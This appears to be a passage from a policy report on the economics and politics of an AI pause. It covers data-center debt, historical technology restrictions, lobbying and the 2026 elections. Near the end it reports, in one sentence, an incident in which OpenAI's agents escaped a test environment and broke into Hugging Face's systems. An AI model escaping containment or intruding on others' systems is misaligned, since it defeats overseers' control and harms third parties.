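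Many of these deals divide the debt into layers, called tranches, and the lowest tranche takes losses first. Under the reported plan, the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic would issue about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In a standard structure, the junior noteholders would bear the first $4.5 billion of losses. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, so many of the later losses would fall on its shareholders.

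It is much harder to find out who owns the riskiest layers across the industry. Sky News Arabia reports that a study published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, found that data-center finance was moving into joint ventures, private-credit funds and separate entities, which makes it difficult to identify who ultimately bears the risk. Social Europe raises the same problem about the middle layers of securitized debt. Regulators can see that a bank has sold some of its risk, but they can't tell from the sale whether the buyer could afford the loss or had borrowed from another bank to make the purchase.

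In January 2026, in *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. By November, 87% of the 23 market participants whom the New York Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring. With so few respondents, the increase is better evidence that some well-informed people became more worried than that the danger grew.

### If the government orders the halt

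Commercial contracts often include clauses that excuse a party when an outside event, such as war or a government order, prevents it from doing what it promised. The wording of these clauses varies, and they frequently do not excuse payment. Public descriptions of the AI contracts include little about a government-ordered halt. Its effect on the parties' obligations would depend on the kind of halt and on terms that few outsiders have seen.

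A training cap would probably not excuse a laboratory from paying, since inference would remain legal. A construction halt, however, might let Anthropic leave its largest computing contracts, because late delivery is one of the grounds for ending them and a developer forbidden to finish a site would deliver late. The developer and its lenders would then have an unfinished building and no tenant. The developer could argue that the government's order excused the delay, which might keep both sides tied to a project that neither could complete. A halt to AI services would give tenants their strongest argument for ending a lease and leave lenders most exposed.

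Guarantees might not settle these arguments. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects disputes over credit protections that fail to take effect when lenders need them. For example, a guarantee against a fall in a site's value might not cover a fall caused by a new law.

Lenders have had some warning that governments may intervene. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more that would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Brill reports that lenders now want faster repayment, stronger lease protections, more collateral and projects that are already complete. These terms would protect lenders against both a halt and weak demand, but would leave tenants and developers with more of the cost. A law imposing a pause could divide the cost differently by extending delivery dates and loan deadlines for as long as the pause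 lasted. That would prevent some defaults, but lenders would have to wait for their money.

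## How the sums compare with technologies restricted in the past

Governments and scientists have held back valuable technologies, and some researchers take this as evidence that money alone could not rule out an AI pause. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified (GM) food, human cloning and geoengineering among the technologies slowed by worries about safety or ethics. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

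Her examples weaken the idea that a profitable technology is unstoppable. But she is guessing at what the technologies were worth, and many of them had no large industry behind them when the restriction began. Whether AI is too big to restrict is a separate question, and answering it requires figures on a common scale.

The table gives revenue, investment and assets at risk for each case as shares of GDP in the year of the restriction. Revenue is what sellers took in, and investment is what they spent on development or new capacity. Assets at risk are what owners had paid for equipment and projects that the restriction might make useless. Revenue as a share of GDP measures an industry's size but not its contribution to output, because revenue includes the cost of supplies bought from other firms. Blank cells mean that no sound figure exists.

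| Case | Yearly revenue | Yearly investment | Assets at risk | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, US, 1974 | 0 | | | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Supersonic airliner, US, 1971 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.09% | Project never revived |
| CFCs, US, 1987 | 0.02–0.06% | | 1.4–2.1% | Still in force |
| GM crops, European Union, 1998 | Close to 0 | | | Six years for approvals; many national bans since |
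| Nuclear power, US, 1979 | 0.4% | | About 3% | No ban, but no new construction for over 30 years |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | 0.3% | | | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Civilian cars, US, 1942 | About 2% | | | Three and a half years |
| For-profit school tutoring, China, 2021 | About 0.6% | | | Still law years later, with weaker enforcement |
| AI, US, 2026 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 3.4% | |

The AI row combines the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, multiplied by four, with the four hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026. Its asset figure is the roughly $1.1 trillion that the hyperscalers spent in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. The table omits share prices because most of the older cases have no comparable figure.

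### Projects that had not begun to earn

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments of this kind until they understood the dangers better. The halt ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference in California, where scientists replaced it with safety rules that still prohibited some experiments. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them. The episode shows that researchers can stop voluntarily for a few months, but nobody was earning revenue from the technique at the time. Genentech, the first company built around it, did not start until 1976.

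Airlines had ordered 122 American supersonic airliners, according to HistoryLink, but no sales had been completed. The government had put about $1 billion into the project by March 1971, when Congress voted to end it, according to AirlineRatings. That averages about $200 million a year over the five years from 1966. Gizmodo reports that Boeing needed at least another $500 million to fly two prototypes.

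President Nixon defended the project partly as support for a struggling industry, much as Sacks defends AI. Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* put aerospace sales at $23.5 billion for 1971, about 2% of GDP, and the industry employed just over a million people after three years of heavy job losses. The Senate still voted against the airliner, by 51 to 46, and ending it led to 7,500 more layoffs.

Congress could drop out of the race to build a supersonic airliner by declining to spend public money, which is much easier than stopping companies from spending their own. The aircraft's commercial prospects were also poor. Even with heavy subsidies, Britain and France built only 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union only 17 Tu-144s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The United States therefore lost little by dropping out. It also banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973,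 a rule that President Trump ordered regulators to repeal in 2025.

European governments stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, when European farmers grew hardly any. Approvals resumed in 2004, but since 2015 individual countries have been able to ban cultivation, and many have. Most of the money at stake belonged to seed companies and farmers in the Americas, and their losses did little to change European policy. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2006, yet GM crops remain rare in European fields. American AI is in a different position because many of its investors and builders vote in American elections.

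### CFCs and their substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronics. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Under the original timetable, countries would hold production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels in 1993 and 50% in 1998 (McDonald, 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*). In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States later brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995.

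CFC sales were small. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year but did not say whether this was the American or the world market. It was probably the world market, since the newspaper's *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont's sales of $600 million made up about a quarter of world supply. The lower figure in the table assumes American sales of about $1 billion.

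Much more money depended on CFCs indirectly. Lieberman (2010), in *The High Cost of Cool*, a critical study that first appeared in the 1990s, counts over $100 billion of American cooling equipment that used CFCs. That equals about 2.1% of 1987 GDP, or 1.4% of 1994 GDP. An unattributed estimate in the Los Angeles Times article *Chlorofluorocarbon Users Are Feeling Pressure to Stop* (1989) put the business that depended on CFCs at $135 billion.

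In the 1970s, DuPont argued against restricting CFCs by citing the size of the industries involved. A spokesman said that industries directly relevant to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy, about 0.5% of GDP, and employed more than 200,000 people. Consumer companies still began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, and the government banned most of them in 1978.

By 1986 DuPont had a financial reason to change sides, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain:

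1. The loss of the American aerosol market left producers with too much capacity and thin profit margins.
2. DuPont had already identified substitutes, but they cost more to make, so customers would not buy them while CFCs remained available.
3. An international limit would force customers to switch.
4. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5–10 times the price of the two main CFCs, with less competition and higher margins.

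DuPont backed international limits that year, after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and stricter American rules began to look inevitable. Its substitutes eventually made more money than its CFCs had, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

The customers could afford the change. Replacing the whole $2.7 billion market at 5–10 times the price would have cost customers worldwide an extra $11–24 billion a year. The actual cost would have been lower, because many users found other methods. Electronics companies, for example, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped needing to clean them. Refrigerant was also a small part of the price of a refrigerator. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated in 1989 that a tripling of CFC prices would add $20–30 to that price.

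Forecasts of the total American cost varied widely. An industry group expected the original 50% cut in CFCs to cost at least $1 billion by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool*, a summary of Lieberman's study, predicted that the full phase-out would cost $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade, with car air conditioners the largest item. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many industries eliminated CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than expected. This is a good reason to be suspicious of cost estimates made before companies have had to look for alternatives, though it does not prove the higher forecast wrong.

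The earlier American ban on CFC aerosols shows the risk of acting alone. The companies in McDonald's data made about 813,000 metric tons of the two main CFCs in 1974 and less than 600,000 in 1982, but other uses and other countries had brought production back to 806,000 by 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. An American cap on AI training could be undercut in the same way if foreign laboratories kept improving their models.

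AI has only a partial equivalent to DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Existing models could keep serving customers under a cap on training, but no product seems ready to give chipmakers and investors the growth they are paying for.

### Nuclear power in the United States and Germany

The United States never banned nuclear power, so the restriction has no clear starting date. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a table of cases from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, starts in 1964 with a canceled plant at Bodega Bay in California. The table above uses 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear plants then supplied about 11% of the country's electricity, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices.

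Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and did not start building a new one until 2013. By the mid-1980s they had invested about $125 billion in nuclear power, nearly 3% of a year's GDP. Some of that money was lost, but most of the finished reactors kept running and earning money.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* blames costly regulation and says that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. This probably overstates regulation's role, since high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also led utilities to cancel plants. But the essay convincingly argues that such rules last because the public blames regulators who approve something that goes wrong and gives little credit to those who approve something useful. The new department in the Sanders and Casar bill might therefore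 be slow to end a pause.

Germany went further and closed working reactors. Before the March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, Germany's 17 reactors supplied around a quarter of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. At wholesale prices of about €50 per megawatt-hour, their output was worth roughly €7 billion a year. After the accident, the government shut eight of them at once and planned to close the rest by the end of 2022, but it kept the last three open until April 2023 because of an energy crisis.

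Political support for Germany's nuclear phase-out was unsteady. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder began the phase-out in 2002 after negotiating with the plant operators, and his successor, Angela Merkel, announced its reversal in 2010, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. Merkel changed her mind because of the Fukushima disaster, and the next government completed the closures. Germany could replace the electricity from other sources, but this cost money and kept some coal plants running longer.

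### Compensation

Compensation can make a restriction easier for its opponents to accept, but it may take years to arrange. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the nuclear phase-out was permissible but that the utilities deserved appropriate compensation. The German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* puts the final sum at about €2.428 billion, covering investments the companies had made and electricity they could no longer generate. In return, the companies agreed to drop all their lawsuits. Vattenfall received about €1.42 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

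The companies settled for far less than they had hoped for. Greentech Media reported that Vattenfall alone had sought almost €4.7 billion in international arbitration. RWE said the agreement paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour of lost generation. At that rate, the whole settlement would cover at most 73 million megawatt-hours, or about half a year's output from the 17 reactors.

Germany paid about a third of the reactors' former yearly revenue in compensation. At the same ratio, the United States would owe Anthropic and OpenAI less than $40 billion, which it could easily afford. Refunding the hyperscalers' $1.1 trillion would be much harder, and covering the $20 trillion that shareholders lose in McCluskey's model would be impossible, so a government would have to choose whose losses to cover. Paying laboratories to cancel computing contracts might be sensible, since those contracts could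 bankrupt them under a training cap.

The German government also did not settle on compensation until 2021, ten years after the closures began. Large utilities could wait that long, but a data-center developer with a loan due in three years could not. American companies might have a weaker legal claim, because US courts often require no payment when a regulation lowers the value of property without taking it.

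As a treaty phased out CFCs, the shrinking legal supply pushed up prices, and the US Congress taxed some of the producers' windfall profits. Wealthy countries also created a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Developing countries used few CFCs, but their consumption was growing fast enough to undermine the treaty if they refused to join. An international AI agreement might need a similar fund for countries that had expected to catch up by building their own models.

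### Two large industries that governments stopped

The US government halted civilian car production in February 1942, two months after the country entered the Second World War. Manufacturers had built about 3.8 million cars the year before, worth roughly $2.6 billion at factory prices. As a share of GDP, that is the largest revenue in the table.

The government could do this because it had urgent work for the same factories. Carmakers switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft engines under military contracts, so most workers and machines did not stay idle for long. Drivers kept the cars they had, though fuel and tires were rationed. The public also accepted the reason for the halt and expected it to end with the war, and production resumed in the summer of 1945.

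The government would probably have to order or finance other projects in advance to protect construction workers in the same way during a halt to AI building. AI chip factories would be harder to repurpose.

For-profit tutoring in China had no such replacement when the government restricted it in July 2021. The new rules barred companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education, and from raising money on stock markets. Press estimates put the industry at $100–120 billion a year. Shares in the largest companies lost most of their value, and one of them, New Oriental, dismissed 60,000 people.

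The government faced no election and little risk that a court would overturn its tutoring ban. Many parents also resented the cost of tutoring, and foreign shareholders took some of the largest losses. But competition for university places continued, so many families hired private tutors illegally, often at higher prices. Companies moved into subjects the ban did not cover, and by 2024 officials were enforcing it less strictly. A halt to AI services might have a similar result, since businesses would still want the work done and could run open-weight models on their own machines.

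### Whether anything of AI's size has been restricted

Relative to the economy, Anthropic and OpenAI take in about as much revenue as Germany's nuclear reactors did and about half as much as Chinese tutoring companies did, so AI's revenue is not exceptional. Germany's restriction has lasted under several governments, so it is the best evidence in the table that a democracy can permanently close a business of that size. But the two AI companies' revenue is growing very quickly, and this comparison may soon be out of date.

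AI stands out for its investment, and none of the lasting restrictions in the table stopped an industry investing at nearly the same rate. As a share of GDP, investment in the airliner was about a hundredth of investment in AI. American nuclear power came closer, but even if utilities had spent their $125 billion in ten years, average annual spending would have been about 0.5% of 1979 GDP, less than a quarter of AI's 2.2%. Railways and telecommunications also had very large investment booms, but those ended in busts rather than because the technologies were banned.

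The assets at risk are more comparable. CFC equipment and American reactors were worth 1.4–3% of GDP, compared with 3.4% for AI infrastructure. But owners of CFC equipment and reactors could keep using most of what they had bought, and drivers in 1942 kept their cars. A cap on AI training would be similar, because data centers could still run existing models. A halt to AI services would be more like Germany's closure of its reactors, but the AI industry has far more invested.

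People have turned down some technologies and practices whose estimated benefits are much larger than today's AI revenue. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere) could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that testing COVID-19 vaccines by infecting volunteers on purpose could have saved trillions of dollars.

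But nobody was already collecting those trillions. Most of the benefits would have gone to the public, and AI Impacts doubts that vaccine makers could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine. It calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, since the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can already charge for their products and borrow against expected sales, so they have a much stronger reason to resist a slowdown. AI Impacts also described its sums as large compared with AI funding, which was around $100 billion a year when the essay was published in 2023. The four hyperscalers now spend more than seven times that.

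### Why past cases are a weak guide

There are few cases to compare, and the search for them favored famous restrictions. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for examples by brainstorming, asking other people and searching existing writing. AI Impacts has investigated only geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials in detail, and it lists CFCs and GM crops as plausible cases it has not examined.

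The project defines a resisted temptation as a case where an actor expected to capture substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harm to others. CFCs after 1986 would probably not qualify, because DuPont expected to gain from the restriction. The case is still a useful precedent for policy, but it does not show a company or a government giving up a great deal of money.

Estimating how an industry's size affects the chance of a lasting restriction would require a list of attempts, including the failures. Many attempts to restrict large industries probably failed in committee and left little record. People also forget technologies that were abandoned early, so a list of remembered cases could miss successes as well. Adding even one case could change the estimate. Prohibition, for example, closed most of the legal American alcohol trade, a large industry, for 13 years and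 under several presidents before its repeal.

Size can also be a result of restriction. The cost of a new technology often falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, five doublings bring a technology's cost down to 33% of its starting level, while one doubling brings it down only to 80%. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power followed such a curve until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction and kept the industry from learning to build more cheaply. If so, the industry's small size in later years was partly a result of the restrictions. Measuring each industry in the year it was restricted reduces this problem, but opposition to American reactors had begun well before 1979.

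The same process could favor an early AI pause. Laboratories would have fewer new products to sell, investors would put less into data centers, and the industry that opposed the pause might be smaller in the fifth year of the pause than in the first. This is also a reason to think that waiting makes a restriction harder, because AI companies have already built much more than nuclear companies had when opposition to them began.

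With so few cases, it is also impossible to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences. CFC sales were small, good substitutes existed, a producer expected to profit, and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica was frightening. Any of these might have been enough to make the treaty possible, or all of them might have been necessary. Car production was a much larger business, but the government could stop it within weeks because military orders replaced the lost work. Having a substitute therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as size, though two such different cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

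AI may also be harder to restrict for reasons unrelated to money. AI Impacts points out that inspectors can easily recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but may struggle to tell a data center training an AI model from one updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a restriction that stops most of them removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a restriction as successful as the one on nuclear power might still fail.

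## How economic exposure becomes political resistance, and where it does not

Germany closed a nuclear industry that earned about as much, relative to the economy, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so income alone does not protect an industry. To prevent a pause, the people who would lose from it also have to influence the officials who could impose it. In the United States they can lobby, fund election campaigns, rely on a president who watches share prices, or appeal to states that want construction work and tax revenue. In 2026 these methods worked much better in Washington than in the states.

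### Why a few large losers have an advantage

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have a little to gain. Suppose a pause would cost ten companies $1 billion each and bring 100 million households a benefit worth $200 each. The households would gain $20 billion in total, twice what the companies would lose. But the most that a company should be willing to spend on fighting the pause is:

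reduction in the chance of a pause × loss if the pause happens

A campaign that made the pause one percentage point less likely would be worth $10 million to each company. Stopping that campaign would be worth $2 to each household. Most households would not try to stop it, partly because they would get the same benefit if somebody else did. Ten companies can also agree to share the cost of a campaign and notice if one fails to pay.

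This advantage shrinks when the larger group can vote, because voting takes little effort. It also shrinks when the harm falls heavily on a few people. Residents near data centers complain of noise, higher energy bills and lower property values, and they can organize with their neighbors or put a question on the local ballot. A halt to construction already has supporters wherever a project is unpopular. A training cap has fewer, because its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, is spread across everyone.

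### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These figures add up to $5.8 million, but a watchdog group puts the total at $7.5 million because the companies use different accounting methods. Adding the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings the nine-month totals to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Nvidia's nine-month total was $6 million. The wider technology industry spends much more. Eleven companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, spent $20 million in the first quarter alone, according to Fortune (2026).

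These are tiny sums compared with what the companies could lose. Nvidia is worth nearly $6 trillion. If a training cap halved its value, which is close to McCluskey's estimate for chipmakers, its shareholders would lose about $3 trillion. Spending $6 million to prevent that would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of a cap by only two in a million. Nvidia could easily spend far more if Congress came close to passing a cap, so the 2026 totals are a poor guide to how hard the industry would fight one.

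Much more money went into the elections, largely through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Half of the donations to Public First's main fund came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

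NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Some of the AI money in the elections therefore opposed weaker rules. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than either group. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that about $224 million of Musk's money supported Republicans in Texas, who then lost nearly every statewide race.

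Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives. The group had spent $8 million against him, but Public First had spent $15 million on his behalf, so it is hard to credit the result to money alone. Leading the Future also lost support as a result of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it.

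Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. One of its riskier choices was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, although pro-industry committees had spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her, according to differing counts. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

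Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive group and has an interest in saying so, but the results mostly support him. Neither super PAC wanted a pause, so the results do not show how effective the industry's money would be in a fight over one. Public First's donors also promote AI, and some might change sides if Congress considered a measure that threatened their investments.

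Opponents of a pause also have an easier task than its supporters, because a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A super PAC whose candidates mostly win safe seats may still have enough allies in Congress to block or weaken a bill.

### Hall's argument about the stock market

The political scientist Andrew Hall, who writes Free Systems, thinks that share prices will limit what any government does about AI. He made the argument in June 2026, a few days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5:

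1. Slowing AI models would slow the economy, because data-center construction depends on the demand that better models create.
2. Trump has staked much of his economic reputation on AI, and he tends to reverse a policy when share prices fall sharply.
3. Investors have learned this. They used to buy shares after his announcements had driven prices down. Now they often do not sell in the first place, which Hall calls the "second order" TACO trade.
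4. Share prices therefore hardly move when the government restricts AI.
5. The longer the boom lasts, the more of the economy depends on it and the more a slowdown would cost politically. AI may become "too big to fail".
6. Democrats would face the same problem in power. They might regulate less than they had promised, for fear that voters would blame them for a crash.

Hall considers whether Trump could hold back Anthropic without slowing the whole industry, since customers might switch to OpenAI. He thinks this would still be risky. Google had committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, Amazon was its main cloud partner, and Broadcom was due to supply it with a large amount of computing capacity. A measure against Anthropic could disrupt all three companies' plans.

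Hall admits that nobody can prove his explanation. He also allows that investors might welcome careful rules that reduced the risk of cyberattacks while letting AI develop at a reasonable pace.

His account has a weak point in its third and fourth steps. Share prices would fall enough to make Trump retreat only if investors thought he might not. If they are certain he will, prices stay high and he faces no pressure from the market. In June the government lifted its restrictions within three weeks without any such fall. It may have feared one, but it may equally have been satisfied by its dealings with Anthropic. The episode is good evidence that an administration can end a restriction quickly, but much weaker evidence that investors made it do so.

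Hall's prediction about the Democrats has not yet had a proper test. They won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take office in January 2027. Representative Greg Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, said that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new majority. But analysts quoted in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) expect gridlock while Trump can veto legislation. The veto also lets Democrats vote for strict limits without fear of causing a crash, because they know the limits will not become law. Their fear of blame will matter much more if they also win the presidency.

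McCluskey expects less resistance than Hall does, even though his model has the S&P 500 falling by more than a quarter. He predicts only "medium-sized" political pressure to weaken a moderately effective pause, because voters worried about their jobs would push hard against weakening it. He also expects pressure from national security officials, but cannot tell which way they would push. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Hall also thinks that substantial job losses would produce a much more powerful backlash against AI. Hall was describing a president in 2026, whereas McCluskey was imagining voters in 2028 who had seen what more powerful systems could do.

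### States that depend on construction

Republican-leaning states had 75% of the data centers under construction before the election and 80% of those in planning, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections*. Construction income did not guarantee political support for AI in these states. The Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, who had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", froze approvals for new data centers in the summer of 2026. In Ohio, both candidates for governor proposed a halt. The Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted to stop approvals until data centers had to give free electricity to nearby residents.

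Trump made the economic case for building. According to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout*, he called Abbott's freeze "a mistake" and said that as a governor he would want the jobs and tax revenue. Few voters seem to have agreed. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada, and the winners in the first three, Gina Hinojosa, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Amy Acton, had promised to pause new construction. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) counts 12 winning governors, out of 34, who support bans or moratoria.

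Local votes were even more one-sided. Communities approved limits on data centers in 44 of the 45 referendums with complete results. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) puts median support at about 77%, both in counties Trump won in 2024 and in those he lost. In Piqua, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters backed a measure aimed at a huge Meta data center, and voters also removed the mayor.

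A planned data center employs nobody yet, while residents already worry about their electricity and water. Workers on existing sites have more to lose, but most of the promised pauses would let them finish the work. Tax income is also a weaker argument than Trump suggested, because many states have attracted data centers by giving up part of it. Arizona's governor has suspended new tax breaks for three years, according to Scripps News' *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*, and Wisconsin's governor-elect wants to end his state's sales tax exemption. An industry association warned after the election that communities could miss out on tax revenue, and that warning may become more persuasive once a town has started spending that revenue.

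The results are not a clear mandate against AI. About a quarter of voters told the AP Voter Poll that data centers were crucial to their choice for Congress, far fewer than named corruption or the cost of living. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites another exit poll in which 56% considered AI and data centers important, but that figure includes voters who called them "a major factor" as well as those who called them crucial. Candidates who wanted a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama.

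### How much construction the new governors could stop

Estimates of the capacity at stake range from a few percent of planned construction to more than three-quarters. Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 45%, with Texas alone accounting for about 25%. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* and Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) count differently.

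| Estimate | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | Planned capacity for 2027–2030 in all states with Democratic governors | 77% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Reuters | Planned capacity in states where Democrats could restrict building | About 45% |
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor backs a pause | 41% |
| UBS, in Reuters | Additions expected in 2028 that pauses could affect | About 30% |
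| Rystad Energy | Expected capacity that still needs approval | 16% |
| Rystad Energy | Expected additions in 2027–2030 that pauses would delay | 2–8% |

The large shares cover projects that a governor might influence, many of which would never have gone ahead. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts for 2027–2030, but Rystad Energy expects them to build only 121. It estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of that, and another year of pauses would raise the delayed capacity to over 10 gigawatts. Most of it would still be running by the end of 2030. Rystad's method may underestimate the effect if approvals are slow to restart, but even its slower case delays only about 7 gigawatts without the extra year.

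Similarly, Goldman Sachs itself still expected in October that the opposition would leave data center growth through 2027 largely unchanged, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. Its 45% figure is therefore a measure of political exposure, not a forecast of lost construction.

The governors' promises are weaker evidence against the economic obstacle than they first appear. They show that politicians in states with a lot of construction can win while promising to interrupt it, but not that those politicians would accept a large loss, because most of the pauses would end once new rules were in place. Acton's conditions, for example, include union labor and full payment of utility costs. Voters and governors were often demanding a better share of the boom rather than an end to it.

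The timing of the Texas freeze's end also suggests that fear of voters had kept it in place. The state's environmental regulator resumed permit reviews at Abbott's request on November 17, two weeks after he lost the election. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, lasting until the legislature passes protections for residents. Republicans still control the Texas Senate, so she will have to bargain with them over the terms for ending it.

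### Savers and public opinion

Savers have much more at stake than the households in Olson's example. A worker with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose $27,800 on paper in the first stage of McCluskey's pause. But she would struggle to separate the pause's effect from that of interest rates or a war, and lobbying on her own would be pointless. She would influence policy mainly through politicians who expect voters to punish them if retirement accounts shrink.

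So far there is little sign that owning shares makes Americans want faster AI. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI, even if that slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In NBC's Election Day exit poll in 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Gallup asked about slower development, but not about a smaller pension or a recession. Support would probably fall if people had to choose between a pause and their savings, though these polls don't show by how much.

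### Laboratories that want to slow down

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, when it had a particular reason to keep investors optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

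The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the co-founder's plan, which does not require anyone to stop training. First, outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with much the same access as employees. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

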